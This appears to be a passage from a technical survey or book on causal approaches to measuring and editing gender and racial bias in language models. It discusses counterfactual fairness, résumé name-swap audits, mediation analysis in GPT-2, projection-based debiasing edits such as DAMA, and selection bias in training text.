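A word swap is a much narrower test. Suppose, in an invented labour market, that women have three years less experience than men on average because they take more career breaks:

experience = 10 − 3A + U

Here A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and U covers everything else, such as when the person started work. Anna has nine years of experience, so her U is 2.

A word swap changes *Anna* to *Adam* and *she* to *he*, but the CV still lists nine years. Counterfactual fairness instead compares Anna with the man she would have been, who has the same U and therefore 10 + 2 = 12 years.

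The table shows how three scoring programs would treat these CVs. All three give 5 points per year of experience. One deducts 2 points for a woman's name, one ignores names, and one adds 15 points for a woman's name to make up for three years of lost experience.

| Program | Anna, 9 years | Adam, 9 years (word swap) | Adam, 12 years (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts 2 for a woman's name | 43 | 45 | 60 |
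| Ignores names | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Adds 15 for a woman's name | 60 | 45 | 60 |

The program that ignores names passes the swap test perfectly but fails counterfactual fairness by 15 points. For the program that compensates for career breaks, these results are reversed. No program that gives any credit for experience can pass both tests in this labour market, because it must ignore the name to pass the swap test, and the three-year difference in experience then affects the scores.

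The swap measures the direct effect of the mention, which is the part of its influence that doesn't pass through anything else on the page. For the program that deducts 2 points, the direct effect is 2 of the 17 points of total difference. The other 15 come through experience, which is a mediator. Neither test can settle whether an employer should compensate Anna for those years, because that is a dispute about which paths are fair.

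The swap also leaves less obvious traces of sex in place. If Anna's CV mentions that she played netball, so does Adam's. A program that marks down CVs mentioning netball will treat the two alike, and the test would miss that discrimination. The test's great advantage is that it needs no equation for experience. Anyone with access to the program can run it, whereas constructing the 12-year CV requires a model.

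### Names on job applications

Social scientists swapped names on résumés to test employers long before anyone applied the method to language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a typically white or typically Black name, so qualifications could not differ systematically between the two groups. The résumés with white names received about 50% more callbacks.

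Language models make this kind of audit easy to run. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities. The model scored women higher than similarly qualified men overall, but scored Black men lower. The 2026 study of Chilean surnames uses the same design to test newer models.

Auditing a program can also reveal more than auditing employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the 2004 experiment could only compare averages. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect of zero can hide strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half. A researcher can submit both versions of every résumé to a program and look at each difference separately.

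The main objection is that a name that suggests a person's race may also suggest their parents' education, their age or the region where they grew up. If a program scores Lakisha below Emily, it may be reacting to any of these. In the Chilean study, Gemini 3.6 Flash strongly associated elite surnames with high status, which shows that the worry is justified for language models. Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired names carefully, but they matched them only on frequency and on how strongly each name is associated with a gender, so one name in a pair may suggest a grandmother and the other a schoolboy.

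Averaging over many names per group removes the names' other signals only if those signals vary independently of race. The audit still shows that the name made a difference, which matters to an applicant who has that name, but it does not show which of the name's associations was responsible. Kusner and colleagues interpret such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, how others perceive it. Whether any swap could isolate race itself depends on what race is, which is disputed.

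### When the program writes the CV

If the model writes the text instead of judging it, the same swap can capture indirect effects as well as the direct one, because nothing holds the mediators fixed. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) considers a prompt that asks for a story about a 40-year-old "recorded as female", including the person's education, employment and salary. Changing *female* to *male* lets the model invent a different education, which may lead to a different job and salary.

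Their method lets a user choose which of these effects to remove. For example, the user may rule out a direct effect of sex on salary but accept an effect that runs through education. The method estimates from population data how the attributes depend on each other and removes the unwanted effects from that estimate. It then draws a person's attributes from the result and has the language model write the story around them. The fairness of the story therefore depends on the population data and the causal graph as well as the language model.

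### When the output should change

Counterfactual data augmentation gives each swapped copy the same correct answer as the original. This assumes that the gender mentioned doesn't affect the correct answer, which is true for "The doctor ran because he was late" but not for "She is pregnant". The assumption also fails when a program gives medical advice about abdominal pain, because its response should differ for a woman and a man.

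Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, met this problem in a program that detects toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their fairness condition requires the scores f of a text x and its swapped version x′ to be nearly equal:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. But "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and argue that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group.

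They compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped copies to the training data. Logit pairing adds to the training objective a penalty for different scores, λ|g(x) − g(x′)|, where g is the score before it is converted into a probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the average difference between paired scores on non-toxic comments, for identity words used in training and for others that the researchers held back.

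| Method | Words used in training | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Augmentation barely helped here, although it had worked well for pronouns. Logit pairing nearly closed the gap for the words it had been trained on, but none of the methods reduced it much for new words. Equal scores could also both be wrong. Under blindness, for example, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both received 61%.

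Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the programs that treated identity words most equally missed more toxic comments. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that the original program had caught and the one with logit pairing missed, and judged 27 of them to be asymmetric. They had tried to avoid this problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where asymmetry should be rarer, but it made little difference. The program learned nearly the same vector for all the identity words, so it ignored the differences between them everywhere, including in insults, where those differences can matter.

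Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most of the field mistakenly equates fairness with treating all groups alike. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by doing this. Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, and the right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of the questions. One question asks whether a baseball cap or a hijab is the headgear that a shop with a no-hats rule might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

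Their measure of difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions where groups should be treated differently. A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0, and guessing among the three options scores one third. A companion measure checks whether the model also draws distinctions where it shouldn't. In tests of ten models, difference awareness was separate from other kinds of fairness, and existing methods for reducing bias could make it worse.

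Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, such as what the law requires, from questions of value, such as whether one group deserves extra help to enter an occupation. The answers to the factual questions are hard to dispute, but someone who opposes affirmative action could reasonably reject some answers to the value questions. More than half of the earlier benchmarks did not specify whether they tested facts or values. If a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" differently, the difference may be an accurate description of the labour market or a failure to describe a fairer one, and the test does not specify which description counts as correct. Lu and colleagues' comparison of "He is a doctor" with "She is a doctor" has the same ambiguity.

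For the swap test, this means that someone must decide, sentence by sentence, whether the output ought to change.

### The same text with the same luck

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, which makes it harder to compare two generated texts. If a model writes one story about Anna and another about Adam, the stories will differ even if the name has no influence. Averaging over many stories shows the name's overall effect, but not how a particular story would have changed. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work out that change by reusing the same random draws.

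They use a known way of separating a model's calculations from its luck. The model computes a score ℓ(w), called a logit, for each possible next word w. A random number u(w) is then added to each score, and the word with the highest total wins:

next word = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + u(w)

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, each word is chosen with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Once the random numbers are fixed, the text is fully determined.

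Suppose a model gives *she* a logit of 1 and *he* a logit of 0 after "The nurse said that", ignoring all other words. It then writes *she* 73% of the time. An intervention makes the two logits equal. With new random draws, half of the sentences would contain *he*, regardless of which word they contained before. If the original draws are reused, every *he* stays, and about 32% of the *she* sentences change to *he*, because the model had chosen *she* in them only due to its higher logit.

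An existing text comes without a record of its random numbers, so the method has to infer them. At each position, it draws a total for the word in the text, then draws lower totals for all other words. Subtracting the logits from these totals gives a set of random numbers that could have produced the text. The altered model then generates a new text with the same numbers. The method thus applies the three steps of counterfactual fairness (inferring the background factors, intervening, and recomputing what follows) to a sentence instead of a person.

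However, the result depends on which random procedure is assumed to generate the text. Other procedures give each word the same probability as this one does but lead to different counterfactual texts, and no experiment on the outputs can determine which is right. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions.

They applied the method to two older models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, to check whether common interventions change only what they are meant to. One intervention shifts the model's internal vectors from those typical of men's biographies towards those typical of women's. Another edits the model's weights to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The models continued 500 Wikipedia sentences, mostly unrelated to either subject, so an ideal intervention would have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. Edits to single facts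 were the most precise, but the new texts still differed from the originals by 10–15%. The gender intervention also altered unrelated sentences. Small changes accumulate because each word affects all the words after it.

The edit succeeded in only 54.6% of 75 sentences about the Louvre itself, and the other sentences still placed the museum in Paris. Where the edit succeeded, it also changed other details. For example, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

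Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes against the edit, because they wanted it to alter only the location. But a museum in medieval Rome might well have had a pope as its founder, just as Anna might have had twelve years of experience as a man. Whether the change of founder is a side effect or a consequence of the new location depends on what the intervention was meant to hold fixed.

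## Tracing and editing gender effects inside a language model

Replacing *nurse* with *man* in a prompt changes the pronoun a language model predicts, but the swap does not show which parts of the model produce the change. To find them, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the model as a causal graph in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The prompt is the cause, the predicted pronoun is the outcome, and every number the model computes in between is a possible mediator, like the choice of department in Berkeley admissions.

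This graph has two advantages over a graph of applicants or word vectors. Its arrows are known, because they are the steps of a program. Modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same, also holds by construction, because a researcher can overwrite one number mid-run and let the rest of the program continue as usual.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

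Vig and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. They treated the entries of each word's vector in each layer as neurons. Each layer also has several attention heads, which determine how much each word's vector is influenced by the other words.

For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", the measure of bias is a ratio of two probabilities:

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

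In one example the model gave *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, so y(nurse) is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y(man) is about 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Let z be a mediator, such as one neuron, and let z(nurse) and z(man) be its values in the two runs. Then

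natural direct effect = y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse) − 1

To measure the direct effect, the researcher enters the prompt with *man* but holds the neuron at its *nurse* value, which leaves only the influence that bypasses the neuron. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps *nurse* in the prompt and sets only the neuron to its *man* value. If that raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. Vig and colleagues then averaged each effect over many prompts.

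### Neurons and attention heads in GPT-2

The experiment combined 17 sentence templates, such as "The ___ laughed because", with 169 occupations to get 2,873 prompts. *Man* replaced stereotypically female occupations, and *woman* replaced stereotypically male ones. The experiment covered five sizes of GPT-2 and, as a control, a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

The average total effect was 112.3 for GPT-2 small, 225.2 for the largest version and 0.12 for the untrained copy. Occupations that people rated as more strongly gendered tended to have larger effects, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale.

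To find where the effect passes through the model, Vig and colleagues changed neurons at the position of the occupation word. The largest indirect effects were in the word embedding and the first layer after it. Changing 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in these two layers.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The occupation enters the model through its embedding, so copying in the whole embedding of *man* is the same as replacing the word and must reproduce the total effect. Later layers carry less of the effect because other words have already taken in information from the earlier ones. But the design does not guarantee this pattern, since none of the five models outside the GPT-2 family showed exactly the same one, and in Transformer-XL the effects grew over the first third of the layers.

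To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues adapted sentences from WinoBias, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". *She* refers to the nurse if the sentence continues "was caring" and to the farmer if it continues "was screaming". The intervention changed *she* to *he*, and the outcome was the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the six heads the search selected first were in layers 4 and 5. One influential head linked the pronoun to the stereotypical occupation, another to the words just after that occupation, and a third to the other occupation. Many of the remaining heads reduce the effect.

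The direct and indirect effects of the attention heads added up to roughly the total effect, unlike the effects at Berkeley. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total when changing the mediator makes the same difference whichever word is in the prompt.

Neurons behaved differently, with individual effects in GPT-2 small that add up to only 4.0, while changing them all together has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but much of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. Seven changes that each double the ratio have individual effects adding up to 7, but together they multiply the ratio by 128, an effect of 127, without any interaction. Similarly, a great many tiny changes that together multiply the ratio by 113 would have individual effects adding up to about 4.7, the natural logarithm of 113. Vig and colleagues report that their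 findings hold under other measures of bias, so some of the reinforcement may still be real.

### What would an unbiased model score?

Suppose a model gives *he* and *she* equal probability after "The nurse said that" but makes *he* 13.1 times as likely as *she* after "The man said that". Its total effect is 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, even though it has no stereotype about nurses and only follows ordinary English usage for *man*.

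To score zero, the model would need the same ratio for *nurse* as for *man*. Either it would give *he* 93% of the two pronouns' combined probability for a nurse, or it would treat *man* as no more male than *nurse*. The untrained copy is close to the second case. The gap between its score of 0.12 and GPT-2's 112.3 therefore shows that GPT-2 learned about gender from its training text, but much of what it learned is the meaning of *man* and *woman*. In the worked example, *man* accounts for 57% of the total effect on a logarithmic scale, and *nurse* for 43%.

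The baseline also changes with the template. Across the 17 templates, the he/she ratio after *man* ranged from 3.0 to 55.4, so a model that gave *he* and *she* equal probability after *nurse* would score between 2.0 and 54.4. Vig and colleagues interpret the larger effects in larger models as evidence of more gender bias. In the occupation prompts, those effects could also reflect a higher he/she ratio after *man* in the largest model.

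The ratio also leaves out other pronouns. *They* was rare in GPT-2, with a probability between 0.2% and 4.2% in one template. But *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that *they* was the most likely pronoun for an accountant, an architect or a bartender in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the most likely pronoun for all three was *she*, so a fixed list of stereotypical pronouns would misdescribe both models.

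Zero is a better baseline for no stereotyping in the WinoBias test, because neither occupation in the sentence is male or female by definition. A model that ignored stereotypes would give the same ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations after *she* and *he*. But Vig and colleagues dropped the sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small, with an average effect of 0.249, compared with 0.115 for all 160. The filter may also explain why the untrained copy scored 0.07 rather than roughly zero.

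The neuron experiment usefully locates the route by which a word's identity affects the pronoun. That route carries both the gender in a word's definition and the gender stereotype attached to it. Replacing *nurse* with *engineer* would come closer to isolating the stereotype.

The same difficulty affects the use of mediation to judge debiasing. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) applied mediation to several retrained versions of GPT-2 small. Training on gender-swapped text lowered the total effect from 2.865 to 2.046. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered it to 1.858. Training the model to detect toxic comments, with no debiasing, lowered it to 0.122, which Jeoung and Diesner interpret as reduced sensitivity to gender bias.

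A more likely explanation is that the model lost some of its ability to predict English. An effect of 0.122 means that the ratio after *man* or *woman* is on average only about 12% higher than the ratio after the occupation, almost the same as for the untrained copy. A model retrained to classify comments may no longer favour *he* after "The man said that". The effects reported for the original model also cannot all be averages of the same kind, because the overall effect (2.865) is lower than both the effect for male occupations (3.964) and the one for female occupations (30.227).

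Debiasing and retraining changed the neurons in the first two layers most. Other tests of the same models gave mixed results on whether the changes helped. With gender-swapped training text, the share of sentence pairs in which GPT-2 scored the stereotypical sentence higher fell from 56.9% to 55.0%, where 50% is neutral. But on one association test adapted from WEAT, the effect size rose from almost zero to 0.93, indicating more bias.

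### Early layers or late ones?

Later studies often locate gender bias elsewhere. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama and BERT. Most of these studies found biased heads and neurons in the final layers, although some models have such neurons near both the first and last layers. *Bias after Prompting* found that attention differed most between matching and mismatched pronoun-occupation pairs in layers 0 and 8.

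Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different words in the prompt. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, used causal tracing to study LLaMA 7B, a 32-layer model. This method adds random noise to the vector of the occupation word, which spoils the prediction, and then restores one original value at a time to see how much of the prediction returns. They restored the outputs of feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every word's vector separately. The clearest gender effects were in layers 0 to 5 at the occupation word and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt. Gender apparently enters at the occupation word in the early layers and reaches the last word, where the model predicts the pronoun, in the later ones, so it can be correct to locate the bias in either early or late layers.

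The result also depends on which component researchers change. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports three comparisons for race at the first layer, at the position of the sentence's subject. Replacing the whole vector there gave indirect effects between 0.58 and 0.66. Replacing feed-forward outputs around that layer gave about 0.1 in two of the comparisons and 0.58 in the third.

### Projection as an intervention

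Mediation analysis changes a vector by copying values from another run, but a researcher can also change it by projection, which deletes part of the vector. Projection only edits a list of numbers when applied to a finished file of word vectors, but in a running model all later layers depend on the vector h. Replacing h with its projection Ph and letting those layers continue is therefore an intervention, do(h = Ph), and the resulting change in the output is a causal effect of the deletion.

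The procedure uses the same formula as hard debiasing. It is causal because the researcher deletes a direction inside a working language model and measures the effects. A method described without a causal graph can therefore be a more genuine intervention than the causal regressions on word vectors.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this idea to find out which grammatical information BERT relies on. They removed a property from BERT's vectors by nullspace projection and measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing any directions from a vector might hurt the predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

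| Property | Classifier accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier could detect the ends of phrases far better than chance, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties in the study, a small sample, the classifier's accuracy on a property had almost no correlation with how much removing it harmed BERT's predictions.

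Projection might also remove more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the deleted property back to the model as an extra input and retraining the last step. Accuracy recovered completely for part of speech, but only to 73.8% for the grammatical relations between words, which took 738 directions to remove. In that case, the projection had also destroyed other useful information. They also found that later layers can sometimes recover a deleted property from what is left. They advise caution about causal conclusions because the classifiers that choose the directions can pick up anything that correlates with the property.

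van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, applied the same kind of projection to gender. They trained a small language model of an older type, an LSTM, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies of it during training. A single entry of the word vectors came to hold most of the gender information. On its own it identified the gender of words such as *son* and *daughter* with about 90% accuracy, against 93% for the whole vector.

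Until then their evidence was correlational. Across occupations, the gender lean of a word's input vector had a correlation of about 0.6 with its lean in the model's output. To test whether the first lean caused the second, they projected gender out of the input vectors and ran the model. They measured the output bias by checking whether the model's vector for a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" was closer to its vector for the same sentence with *man* or with *woman* in place of *janitor*. Three rounds of projection reduced this bias considerably and barely affected the prediction of ordinary text, but predictions got worse from the fourth round on. The method worked much better on the fully trained model than after one pass through the training text, when gender was less concentrated.

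In the input vectors, one round of projection reduced the female lean of words such as *nurse* but increased the male lean of words such as *engineer*, probably because the dominant entry mainly marked female words. But in the output, the same round reduced the male bias more than the female bias, and van der Wal and colleagues could not explain why. A score averaged over all occupations would hide both results.

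*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) applies projection to models that answer questions about images. Removing one gender direction at one layer of Qwen2-VL reduced the share of "female" answers for nurses to 30%. The remaining "female" answers are presumably due to other directions and layers that also carry gender information. Adding the direction in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, averaged over three occupations. Random directions of the same size had neither effect, so damage to the vectors does not explain the result.

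Copying and projection are slightly different tests. Copying a neuron's value from the *man* run changes everything that neuron encodes, including anything unrelated to gender. Projection can remove a single direction spread over many neurons, but only if the researcher finds the right one.

### Writing a projection into the weights

A projection during a run has to happen again for every prompt. Limisiewicz and colleagues made it permanent. They also replaced the he/she ratio with a measure that separates stereotypes from definitions, using the crowd ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected:

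p(he) − p(she) = aₛxₛ + a_f x_f + b

Here xₛ is how strongly people associate the occupation with men or women, and x_f is how far the occupation's definition determines gender. *Lifeguard* has xₛ = 0.6 (male) and x_f = 0. A model without stereotypes has aₛ = 0 regardless of what it predicts for *waitress*, so aₛ avoids the problem with the zero of the total effect.

Causal tracing pointed to two groups of layers. They chose the upper group because it seemed to carry less of the definitional gender. Their method, DAMA, then edits each of nine upper layers of LLaMA 7B in four steps:

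1. Record the vector that enters the last step of the feed-forward block for each stereotypical prompt.
2. Find the outputs of the block that would make the model predict *he*, *she* or *they*.
3. Use partial least squares, the regression method from Ding and colleagues' work on word vectors, to find the directions that link the recorded vectors to these outputs.
4. Multiply the block's output weights W by a projection that removes those directions, so that W becomes (I − P)W.

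The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. The table shows the coefficients before and after editing for four sizes of LLaMA.

| Model | Stereotype coefficient, aₛ | Definition coefficient, a_f |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 |
| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 |

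In the 7B model, the edit eliminated the stereotype but also 88% of the influence of definitions, so the model would hardly favour *she* after "The waitress said that". The larger models kept between half and four fifths of that influence, but also 40% to 74% of the stereotype. The edit mostly weakened gender in general, as half-sibling regression did with *waitress*. Causal tracing found layers where stereotypes were relatively prominent, but no place where they were separate from the meaning of words.

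The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. On WinoBias, the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences fell from 40.3 to 31.5 points in the 7B model, and overall accuracy fell from 59.1% to 57.3%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 26.1 to 28.9. Scores on four sets of exam questions changed by at most one point, except that the 65B model lost about six points on one set.

### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

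Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested internal edits on hiring decisions. They asked models whether to interview job applicants and varied the names on real résumés to suggest the applicant's race (Black or white) and gender (female or male). All prompts included an instruction not to discriminate.

With short, simple prompts, the anti-discrimination instructions brought the differences in interview rates close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The differences returned when the prompt included details a real employer might add, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11% in Mistral Small 24B and was 6–9% in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap was 12% when averaged over four versions of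 the instruction, but it reached 15% for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap in that setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the name reversed the decision, and it never mentioned race or gender.

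For four open models they then edited the internal vectors. They took a separate set of artificial decision prompts and computed the difference between the average vectors for the two groups. After adjusting for how much each entry normally varies, they scaled this difference to length 1 to get a direction u. The edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edited vector always has v′ · u = b, so race or gender no longer makes a difference along that direction. Setting b to zero would give ordinary projection. They applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every word.

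The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The edit also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university or a mostly white one. A university also suggests prestige and region, so this test has the same weakness as name swaps. But the race direction came from prompts unrelated to universities, and removing it shrank the gap, which makes race a more plausible explanation than prestige alone.

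Karvonen and Marks found gaps only in favour of Black and female applicants, even after they deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same direction for race and gender, and a penalty for disabled applicants. Other studies found different patterns. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore, where languages and hobbies still hinted at the applicant's background. Résumés that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man did better than those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in the job advertisement favoured non-white applicants, while language about "cultural fit" put them at a disadvantage.

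This variation favours the midpoint edit, because moving everyone to the same position does not require predicting which way the bias will run, while using an instruction or a correction that favours one group does. However, each characteristic needs its own direction, and Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and white) and gender (female and male). Editing for these two probably would not remove the penalty for disability, and *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

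The edit targets the direct effect of the applicant's apparent race or gender, holding the rest of the résumé fixed. It does not correct for years of experience an applicant may have lost for reasons related to race or gender.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at the layers where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts, such as the city in which a building stands, through GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then edited each fact at various layers and compared the results.

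Edits did not succeed more often where tracing found stronger effects. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tested several editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

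They still think tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, but they think successful editing depends on where a change can override that information. Many layers might be able to store a fact even if only some of them do.

The experiment concerned facts, and stereotypes might behave differently. DAMA provides a little evidence that they do. Tracing suggested that the last layers of LLaMA slightly counteract gender bias, and extending the edit to the last two layers made the results worse. But Limisiewicz and colleagues started every edit in that comparison at the same upper layer, so the comparison does not show whether editing early layers would have worked as well. Karvonen and Marks, who achieved the largest and most consistent reductions of bias in decisions, edited every layer and did no tracing. For now, the case for choosing layers by tracing is weak, and it is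 safer to try edits in several places and measure the results.

### Vectors the model would never produce

A more general objection is that these interventions put the model in states that no text would produce. When one neuron has its *man* value and all the others have their *nurse* values, the combination may not match any real prompt. Such vectors did not occur in training, so the later layers' response to them may reveal little about how the model normally works. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments and describes its results as changes in output after replacing internal values, not as natural causal pathways.

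Controls partly address the objection. If a random change of the same size has little effect, as in the amnesic probing and image experiments, the model is responding to the chosen direction and not just to an unfamiliar vector. Restoring the deleted property, as Elazar and colleagues did, shows whether its absence caused the damage.

Keeping the edited vectors close to ordinary ones also helps. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender components to zero. Two models still functioned, but the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers, possibly because zero is far from any value they normally produce. Moving the components to the midpoint between the groups removed the bias and kept the Gemma-3 models working, though their MMLU scores fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points.

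The midpoint may still not correspond to any real applicant, so the objection is still partly valid as a criticism of explanations. It matters less for a repair, because users can judge a repair by its results. In settings where the four models had already shown little bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

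## When an association between gender and occupation is called spurious

Karvonen and Marks removed differences between applicants without asking what had caused them. Many other causal methods begin with the cause. They describe the link between *nurse* and *she* as spurious and try to remove whatever makes it so. But researchers mean at least three different things by "spurious":

- A confounder produces the link. Sex influences both hair length and occupation, so nurses have longer hair than engineers on average, but growing one's hair does not make anyone a nurse.
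- Selection produces the link. Two traits are unrelated in the population, but some combinations of them are more likely than others to enter the data.
- The link is real but irrelevant to the task. Cows often stand on grass, so a program that looks for grass will often find a cow. Shortcuts like this are often true in the real world, as McMilin notes in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022).

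Each meaning needs its own remedy. A researcher can hold a confounder fixed or reweight a selected sample, but an irrelevant link may need no correction in the data at all. The program just has to stop using it. (The "spurious effect" that Okanović and colleagues measure is closest to the first meaning: it is the part of a group difference that comes from background variables such as age.)

### Who gets written about

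A hypothetical town has 500 men and 500 women, including 100 surgeons of each gender. Local texts mention 10% of the male surgeons and 5% of everyone else.

| Group | In the town | In the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 100 | 10 |
| Female surgeons | 100 | 5 |
| Other men | 400 | 20 |
| Other women | 400 | 20 |

Ten of the 15 surgeons in the texts are men, although half of the town's surgeons are women. A language model trained on these texts would learn to assign a higher probability to *he* than to *she* after *surgeon*.

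Nobody could detect the mistake from the texts alone, because a town with 200 male surgeons instead of 100, where writers mention 5% of everybody, would produce the same counts. Someone who knows the first town's mention rates can correct its texts by counting each mention of a female surgeon twice, but the same correction would hide a real difference in the second town.

Writing more about men than women is not enough to link *surgeon* with men. Suppose writers mention 20% of male surgeons, 10% of female surgeons, 10% of other men and 5% of other women. Men then make up two thirds of both the surgeons and the other people in the texts. The model would favour *he* equally for surgeons and everyone else.

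### Dates, countries and pronouns

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for selection effects in real models. Occupations were a poor test because many of their links with gender reflect real inequality. McMilin used dates and places instead, on the assumption that both sexes are equally common in every period and country. The graph for Wikipedia biographies is:

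- date → access to resources ← gender
- access to resources → entry in Wikipedia

Access is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Birth date and gender are independent in the population, but they generally become associated among people who had enough access to become notable. Few women born in 1820 have a Wikipedia entry, so within Wikipedia an early birth date makes it more likely that the person is a man.

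McMilin used BERT and RoBERTa to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953", with years from 1801 to 2011. Later years made female pronouns more likely, with correlations above 0.75. The results were similar but slightly weaker for countries ranked by gender equality.

These patterns fit the selection graph but have another possible explanation. Older writers often used *he* for a person of unknown sex, so a model could learn to link early dates with *he* even from texts that covered women and men equally. A comparison of two models with different training data offers better evidence. McMilin added the names of Reddit forums to the sentences, ordered by the share of women among their commenters. The link with gender was five to ten times as strong in RoBERTa, whose training data included pages shared on Reddit, as in BERT. Still, two models are a small sample,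 and McMilin asks for more robust testing.

### Sentences that leave gender open

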